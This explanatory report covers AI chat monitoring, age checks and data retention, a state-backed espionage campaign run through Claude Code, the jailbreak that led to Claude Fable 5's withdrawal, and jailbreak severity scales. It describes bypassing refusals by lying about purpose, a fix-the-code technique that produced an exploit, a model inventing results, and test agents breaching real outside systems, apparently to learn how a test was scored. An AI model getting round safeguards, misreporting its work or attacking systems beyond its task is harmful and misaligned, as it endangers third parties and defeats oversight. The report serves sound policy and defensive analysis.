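OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Parents who use its parental controls, introduced the following month, can receive safety notifications about their teenagers. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who can choose a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify. Because the adult chooses the contact in advance, the feature respects the user's wishes much better than an unexpected call to the police, but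 it can only help people who turn it on.

Human review is difficult at this scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026 would include 1.35 million such people. Spending five minutes on each would take reviewers 112,500 hours a week, the work of about 2,800 full-time staff. In practice, software has to select which of these cases reviewers see.

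### Stored chats and who may read them

Reviewers can examine a pattern only if the company has kept the messages that form it. Under its 2025 policies, OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but could keep it longer for security or legal reasons. It gave no fixed limit for flagged chats. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

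Both companies allowed authorised staff to read conversations when investigating possible violations, and OpenAI also gave some outside contractors access. Keeping a score instead of the full chat exposes less, but a record that links a named person to a high score for suicide risk is still very sensitive, and it is hard to challenge once the messages behind it are gone.

### Estimating a user's age

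To apply stricter rules to children, a company has to work out which users are children. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system bases its prediction on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use the product over time. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can prove their age by sending a selfie to an outside verification company. Anthropic limits Claude to adults and looks for users who say they are younger.

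The Raines want the court to order age verification for every user, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. Verification would probably be more accurate than predicting age from behaviour, but millions of adults would have to hand over a face scan or an identity document, which would be a target for theft. Prediction avoids most of those checks, but it requires monitoring how everyone uses the service.

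Knowing a user's age is also not enough. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that Adam was 16.

### The case for wider monitoring

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that OpenAI told neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If their account is accurate, OpenAI had evidence of the danger that his family lacked, and more than three weeks to warn them.

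The argument for acting on such evidence is that the company has already collected it by scanning messages with software, so staying silent does little for the user's privacy and leaves a child in danger. Tracy Vaillancourt, a professor who specialises in violence prevention, told The Straits Times that the failure to report Van Rootselaar was "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

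Supporters can also point to therapists, who keep patients' secrets with exceptions. California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist may have to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. But the comparison is limited because a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while OpenAI's reviewer usually sees only text from a stranger.

### The case for confidentiality

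Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People tell chatbots about violent thoughts, illegal drug use and abuse at home partly because they expect nobody else to find out. If they learn that a remark could lead to a police visit, some will stop asking for help, including people who were never dangerous.

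A false alarm also does much more harm when it leads to a report than when it blocks a student's chemistry question. A wrongly reported user may have to explain private thoughts to armed officers, perhaps during a mental health crisis. Warning a parent can also harm a teenager who was writing about that parent's violence.

Stored chats create further risks for everyone. The Chat & Ask AI exposure showed that even a question the model refuses can leave the user with a damaging record. Courts can also demand these records. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI had to keep preserving new chats until September.

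### Compromises and their costs

**On-device checks** run a classifier on the user's phone or computer. The device could show a helpline number or alert a parent without adding to the company's records. But ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would still receive the conversation. The user could disable the check, and a phone can run only a fairly small classifier. No human can correct the classifier's mistakes unless the device sends the messages to somebody.

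Deleting chats sooner leaves less for thieves, courts and curious employees to find. If OpenAI had erased everything after 30 days, it would still have had the messages from Mathias Habib's last 23 days, but it would have lost the early part of the rise in Adam Raine's flagged messages. It would also have erased Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats long before the attack, so it could not have reconsidered them under looser criteria or given them to investigators. Keeping only flagged chats for longer reduces the amount stored, but those are often the chats that would hurt users most if they leaked.

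**Aggregate analysis** lets staff look for patterns across many users without seeing individual chats. In Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of groups above a minimum size. They might notice a new kind of misuse or a subject on which the filter often makes mistakes. But they could not identify one child at risk, and a person planning a shooting might not appear in any group large enough for them to see.

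Narrow criteria for referring users to the police keep most innocent users from being reported, but they miss dangerous people who don't describe a specific plan. OpenAI's looser criteria should catch more of them. But violent attacks are so rare that most of the additional reports will probably be false alarms.

A company can reduce these harms by using different thresholds for different responses. It might show the user a helpline number on weak evidence, have a person review the chats on stronger evidence, and call the police only for a serious threat. If the user is a child, the company could warn a parent sooner than it would call the police, unless the chats suggest that the parent is part of the danger.

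*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that Canada should demand more openness from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. OpenAI could publish its criteria for referring users to police, the number of people it refers and how many of those referrals police considered useful. Publishing detailed criteria would help some dangerous users avoid detection, but the numbers alone would reveal little to those users. The numbers would also let outsiders see whether looser criteria were identifying real threats or mainly sending police to the homes of people who had confided in a chatbot.

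## Cyberattacks and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of users was breaking into organisations' computers with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

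### What Claude did in the espionage campaign

People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and break in through it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take, so the 80% to 90% figure reflects Claude's share of the work more than its control over the attacks.

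Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are a smaller obstacle for a hacker than for a novice making a weapon, because a hacker can test a password in seconds.

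Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Some outside security researchers criticised these omissions and doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. The report also urges security teams to use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. But a company has little to gain from admitting that spies used its product, so the basic account is credible even if the size of Claude's contribution is uncertain. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, which suggests that Claude gave them speed and scale more than new methods.

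### A bypass with victims outside Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that by misrepresenting their purpose, and many of their requests looked legitimate on their own.

For Anthropic, this was a content bypass, because the operators used their own accounts and did not expose any other Claude user's data. But it was also a breach of security and privacy for the organisations they broke into. Those organisations had no part in the conversations and may not have been Anthropic's customers. If severity were rated only by harm to other users of the same product, the attacks would have been recorded as having no victims.

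Claude Code also carried out much of the attack itself, instead of giving advice that someone else had to act on.

The scale of the activity eventually exposed the operators. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. As with Adam Raine's messages, the pattern across many requests revealed more than most of the requests did individually. But some of the intrusions had already succeeded by the time Anthropic had seen enough requests to recognise the pattern.

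### How the US government came to restrict Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model, Mythos, to a small group of companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public, but wanted companies that run important systems to find and repair flaws in them before attackers did.

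On June 9, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cyber work. The safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping ordinary customers from the abilities Anthropic had been withholding.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those safeguards within days, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at their suggestion. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*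 (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials gave it 90 minutes and no earlier warning. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

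The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening.

Export controls normally govern the sale or transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The department had also advised in published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no underlying code or technology. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence that names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all non-Americans. An Anthropic customer with employees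 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

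### What Amazon's researchers demonstrated

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. She describes the paper in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but wrote repairs when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

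Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, Amazon's technique gave an attacker almost no added capability, because the same help was available without bypassing Fable 5's filter.

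Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and it chose the models and ran the tests itself. Even if a weaker model can find a flaw, it may not do so as quickly or reliably. Outside experts could add little on this point in June. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), and they could say from experience that other models do similar work. But Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

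Moussouris goes further and denies that the researchers bypassed a safeguard. Defenders routinely find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. In her view, a model that helps with this is doing "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She also argues that removing a model's ability to find flaws would make it worse at defence, because it has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

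Kahn points out that an attacker could also use the process to discover flaws, since each repair shows where one was. Attackers already study published security patches for this reason. Anyone can look up a known flaw in open-source software, so an attacker gains almost nothing from a model that finds it again. A flaw that nobody else has found is much more valuable, but Amazon's tests, as Moussouris describes them, did not show Fable 5 finding one in real software.

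### The administration's reasons

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps defend government systems, to review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could remove the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

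Responding to the complaint that other models could do the same things, an administration official told Axios that those models did not pose the same risk because none had reached the capability level of Mythos. A flaw in Fable 5's filter could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model's filter, because Fable 5's filter blocks access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic had little basis for objecting when officials treated those abilities as dangerous, since it had spent months telling the public that they were.

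The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, quotes a senior official who called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic told officials that the bypass was narrow and did not justify a recall. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all releases of leading models.

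In July, the head of the department's export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had conducted a review, and said the law did not require one. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly it assessed the risks in the day between Jassy's call and the order.

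Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan report that trust had also suffered over Mythos itself, after Anthropic extended access to more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

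### What officials feared

Nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique gave users access to Mythos's unusual ability to find very difficult flaws and combine them into an attack. Nobody has reported an attack that used the technique, either.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not establish how the group got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak. The NSA's conclusion may rest on secret evidence, but the public evidence does not show that anyone removed all of Fable 5's safeguards.

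The fear was still reasonable. GTG-1002, a state-backed group, had already used a Claude model weaker than Fable 5 for espionage. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute bypassed the safeguards in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer tasks by agents within days. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak before the release, but a more serious bypass than Amazon's was clearly possible.

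Amazon's finding was therefore a good reason to investigate quickly, but weak evidence for a worldwide ban. If Anthropic's tests are correct, the ban barely hindered attackers, who could use other models for the same work, but it deprived defenders of a better tool for almost three weeks. The ban would have been easier to justify as a short pause while the government looked for a larger hole, but Lutnick did not describe it that way in his letter and set no end date.

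### Four categories of cyber request

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the rules its cyber classifiers are supposed to apply. Most security skills are dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defence, so the company sorts requests by how much they help each side.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system, stealing data | Block all of it |
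| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by trying to break in, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
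| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, studying logs after an attack | Allow it; a block is probably a false positive |

Some prohibited actions also have legitimate uses. For example, defenders sometimes practise moving data out of a network to test their alarms. Anthropic bans such requests anyway because it believes they would help attackers much more than defenders.

The boundary between high and low risk moves as other models improve. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding a flaw that no other model can find, but wants it to find and fix the flaw once many models can. This policy makes sense but is difficult to apply with a filter, because the request may not show how hard the flaw is to find, and a classifier can't easily check whether rival models would find it in the same code.

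### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin works like the stricter thresholds described earlier, but it also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

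Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's technique, which it describes as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is fair for the repairs but less so for the exploit, because writing exploits is on Anthropic's own high-risk list and the company says it blocks their automatic generation. The better defence of Fable 5 is that much weaker models could write the same exploit.

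The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, not all jailbreaks or harmful requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5's clean result in FAR.AI's July tests, which included requests for help with cyberattacks, gives some outside support for that view.

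When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The classifier therefore probably does little to keep this help from an attacker, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses the request. The classifier is more useful against attempts to extend the technique to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

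Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any repair would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this has happened, because defenders now get a weaker model's help whenever the filter misjudges them, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. If Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, she was wrong to say that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was right that the repair would weaken the model for defence, but how much is unknown because Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate.

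Fable 5's safeguards also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks and look for patterns of misuse. A security team's data could include details of flaws it has not yet fixed.

### Why a filter can't see permission

Suppose two people ask Claude to check whether an outsider could get past a hospital's login page. One works for a security firm the hospital hired, and the other wants to steal patient records. If they type the same words, a classifier will give them the same score, as it would for the toxicologist and the terrorist in the earlier example.

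The hospital gave permission to only one of the two users, and nothing in the text can prove which. Either can claim to have permission or paste in a letter that appears to grant it, and the dishonest user has more reason to make the claim convincing. GTG-1002's operators lied about their purpose, and Claude had no independent way to check their story.

Even if a model knew a user's intentions, it could not tell from them alone whether a security test was authorised, because authorisation also depends on the system's owner. A student who tests a bank's website without asking is breaking in, even with good intentions. A professional may have permission to test one of a client's servers but not another, and that permission may be temporary.

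This limit is harder to enforce than the one on chemistry questions. Many recipes for poison gas are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. But much of the forbidden work in cybersecurity is also part of some people's ordinary jobs. A filter that has only the text can block all of this work, allow all of it, or guess from weak clues such as the user's tone.

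### What verified access would change

A company can get better evidence by checking who its users are before it gives them access. Anthropic says it will block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has such controls. Project Glasswing is already a narrow version of this, since only selected organisations can use Mythos 5. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

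Verification would mean fewer refusals for professionals, because the company could apply a looser threshold to people whose employer and work it has confirmed and keep the strict one for everyone else. An attacker would have to steal a verified account or create a convincing false identity, and would risk leaving a trail. CNAS also lists restricting a model to verified users as one possible response to a jailbreak, between repairing the filter and cutting off all public access. In June, Anthropic had no such system ready for Fable 5, so an order about foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone.

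A user whose identity has been verified may still lack permission to test a particular system. A stricter scheme could require proof of the owner's permission, for instance by asking the user to place a code on the website they want to test. Software could then block the agent from connecting to any other address. This would replace a judgement about meaning with access control. But Anthropic could enforce the limit only on tools it runs itself. GTG-1002 connected Claude to its own attack tools, and a company that supplies only the model can't control where such tools connect.

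Verified users can also do harm. An employee may abuse their access, a thief may take over a user's account, and a government can set up a plausible security firm as cover for its spies. The company would still need to filter the most dangerous requests and monitor how people use the model. The dispute over the South Korean firm shows that even a short list of large organisations can be hard to agree on.

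Wrongly excluding people is a more serious problem. Moussouris expects most defenders will never qualify for Mythos. Volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small hospital may have no security staff at all. Nationality is an especially poor test, because the June order shut out foreign researchers who worked on Claude's safety, while its text allowed access to any American criminal. A fair scheme would need to let individuals apply, explain each refusal and allow appeals.

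### When no user asked for the attack

In July 2026, agents under test entered real outside systems that no user had asked them to enter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In these cases the models themselves caused the breaches, without a jailbreaker or outside attacker. A content filter would have helped little, because the testers wanted the agents to hack, just not those targets. The relevant defence is containment, which means closing the network routes out of the test environment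 and giving the agents no passwords that work elsewhere.

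## Scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to measure the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. CNAS quotes Anthropic calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which describes how many tasks the technique worked on. The administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner", a statement about its trust in the source. Neither description indicates how much the technique would have helped an attacker.

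Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have since drafted scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Both scales are modelled on the system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

### How CVSS scores a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* has four groups of measurements:

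- **Base** covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Examples are whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much private data the flaw exposes.
- **Threat** covers what changes over time, such as whether attackers already have working code.
- **Environmental** covers the circumstances of one organisation, such as how important the affected computer is to it.
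- **Supplemental** adds information that does not change the score.

If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental values, the calculation uses the worst case for each. Many organisations use only the Base score to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that this has worked badly, because a Base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. It reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure based on more of the context.

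### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 points: nothing beyond those tools | 4 points: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
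| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 points: a single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 points: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full points: public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

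Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes a week of expert prompting but gets the model to write an attack few professionals could write would score high for capability gain and low for ease. If many of the model's attacks fail and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, the score for capability gain goes down, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

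The points add up to a provisional level, which can be CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The exact cut-offs between levels are unconfirmed, as are the maximum points on the last three axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a textbook example of SQL injection.

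If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produces something alarming in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to block it.
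- It becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known problem.

A company isn't allowed to lower the level once the marks are added up, but it can still get a lower level by giving low marks in the first place.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each:

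| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Someone with a high degree of knowledge must steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
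| Ease of discovery | Requires a lot of money, special access or specialised computing | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. The ceiling makes sense because being easy to find does not make a jailbreak serious if it gives people nothing new. The floor is also reasonable because a rare technique that unlocks a dangerous ability may become public within a month.

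Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a jailbroken model that only helps with one would score zero for capability gain. It would score higher if it helped someone carry out a better attack than they could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their usage policies and standard cybersecurity ratings.

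On the capability gain scale, graders compare the jailbroken model with other tools to assign a zero, but with the same model without safeguards to assign a three. A complete jailbreak of a model that is no better than its rivals therefore qualifies for both scores. The Forum's emphasis on new capability suggests that such a jailbreak should score zero, but graders will need a clear rule.

The framework is still a draft. The Forum set a deadline of December 21, 2026 for comments and advised people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware found the draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped to write it.

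### CNAS's four axes

CNAS proposed its own axes for rating a jailbreak's seriousness a few days before Anthropic restored Fable 5. The axes have no point values and are not limited to cyberattacks.

| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker newly do? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
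| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it keep working over a long task? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth ranges from a single exchange, through a longer conversation, to an agent working on its own for a long time. It is a useful addition because the GTG-1002 spies, for example, needed Claude to keep working for hours, and a jailbreak that lasted for one answer would have been much less valuable to them. Anthropic's ease axis partly covers depth, since a jailbreak that keeps failing takes more human work, but a grader could easily overlook how long a jailbreak lasts.

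CNAS's diffusion axis also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Someone who reads about a technique still has to make it work, whereas anybody can copy a prompt.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to record their activity. An outsider could take over a server by sending it a short piece of text for Log4j to record. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* notes that the flaw received a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible.

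Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have scored high because it gave an attacker something extremely valuable. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets the model to do the same thing has a capability gain of zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The CVSS Base score has not changed, because a server that still runs the old software is as exposed as before. The two scores can differ because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates the model's help in finding it.

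The 2021 case also shows why graders need permission to raise a level. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, and the jailbreak can be used only to find Log4Shell, needs skilled prompting and is known to one trusted researcher. It might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5. A public prompt that gives attackers slightly better help with many tasks might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, a total of 13. Few people would consider the second jailbreak more dangerous. Graders could raise the first jailbreak's level because Log4Shell was a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, but they couldn't lower the second's. The Forum's ceiling should handle the second jailbreak better, because a low capability gain limits the final rating.

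### The Fable 5 report under two assumptions

Anthropic says that weaker models could write the same exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. The table scores the technique under the CJS rules twice, first assuming that Anthropic's account is right, then assuming that the technique gave an attacker a real advantage. The scores are illustrative and again assume that each axis runs from 0 to 4.

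| Axis | On Anthropic's account | If the gain was real: low marks | If the gain was real: high marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models did the same | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1, for a few kinds of flaw | 3, for many kinds of code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 1, because the researchers took several manual steps | 2, because software might do some of those steps |
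| Discoverability | Not scored | 0, because a trusted company reported it privately | 4, because anyone might ask a model to fix code |
| Total | 0 (CJS-0) | 5 | 13 |

The main disagreement is therefore about capability gain. One question is whether Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair, which an independent laboratory could check by repeating it. The other is whether the technique also unlocked the ability to find flaws that other models miss, which Amazon's tests could not show. Answering that would require trying the technique on difficult flaws that were not yet public and comparing the results with those of other widely available models and of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

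Fable 5's underlying abilities are a good reason to run such a test quickly, but they aren't evidence that this technique gave access to them. The published evidence better supports a rating of CJS-0, which should be provisional until someone runs the test.

Under CNAS's proposal, the same evidence would give a low mark for unlocks. The other three axes would still count, because CNAS has no rule that stops the assessment.

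### When the baseline moves

Measuring capability gain against current tools avoids wasting effort on jailbreaks that add nothing to them. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later.

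A moving baseline can hide a large change made in small steps. Suppose each of five successive models cuts the time an attack takes by 20%. Each jailbreak saves only 20% compared with the previous model, but after all five the attack takes about a third of the original time (0.8⁵ is about 0.33). The ratings could stay low while the danger to the public grew. A grader could guard against this by also comparing each jailbreak with what was possible on a fixed date, such as January 2026, and publishing both results.

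The baseline also depends on how well other companies protect their models. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If a jailbroken Grok gave help as good as a jailbroken Claude's, a Claude jailbreak would add very little, and Anthropic could fairly rate it zero. But if one new technique worked on every leading model, and jailbroken rivals counted as existing tools, each company could point to the others and rate the technique zero. The baseline should therefore exclude help available only through the jailbreak under review.

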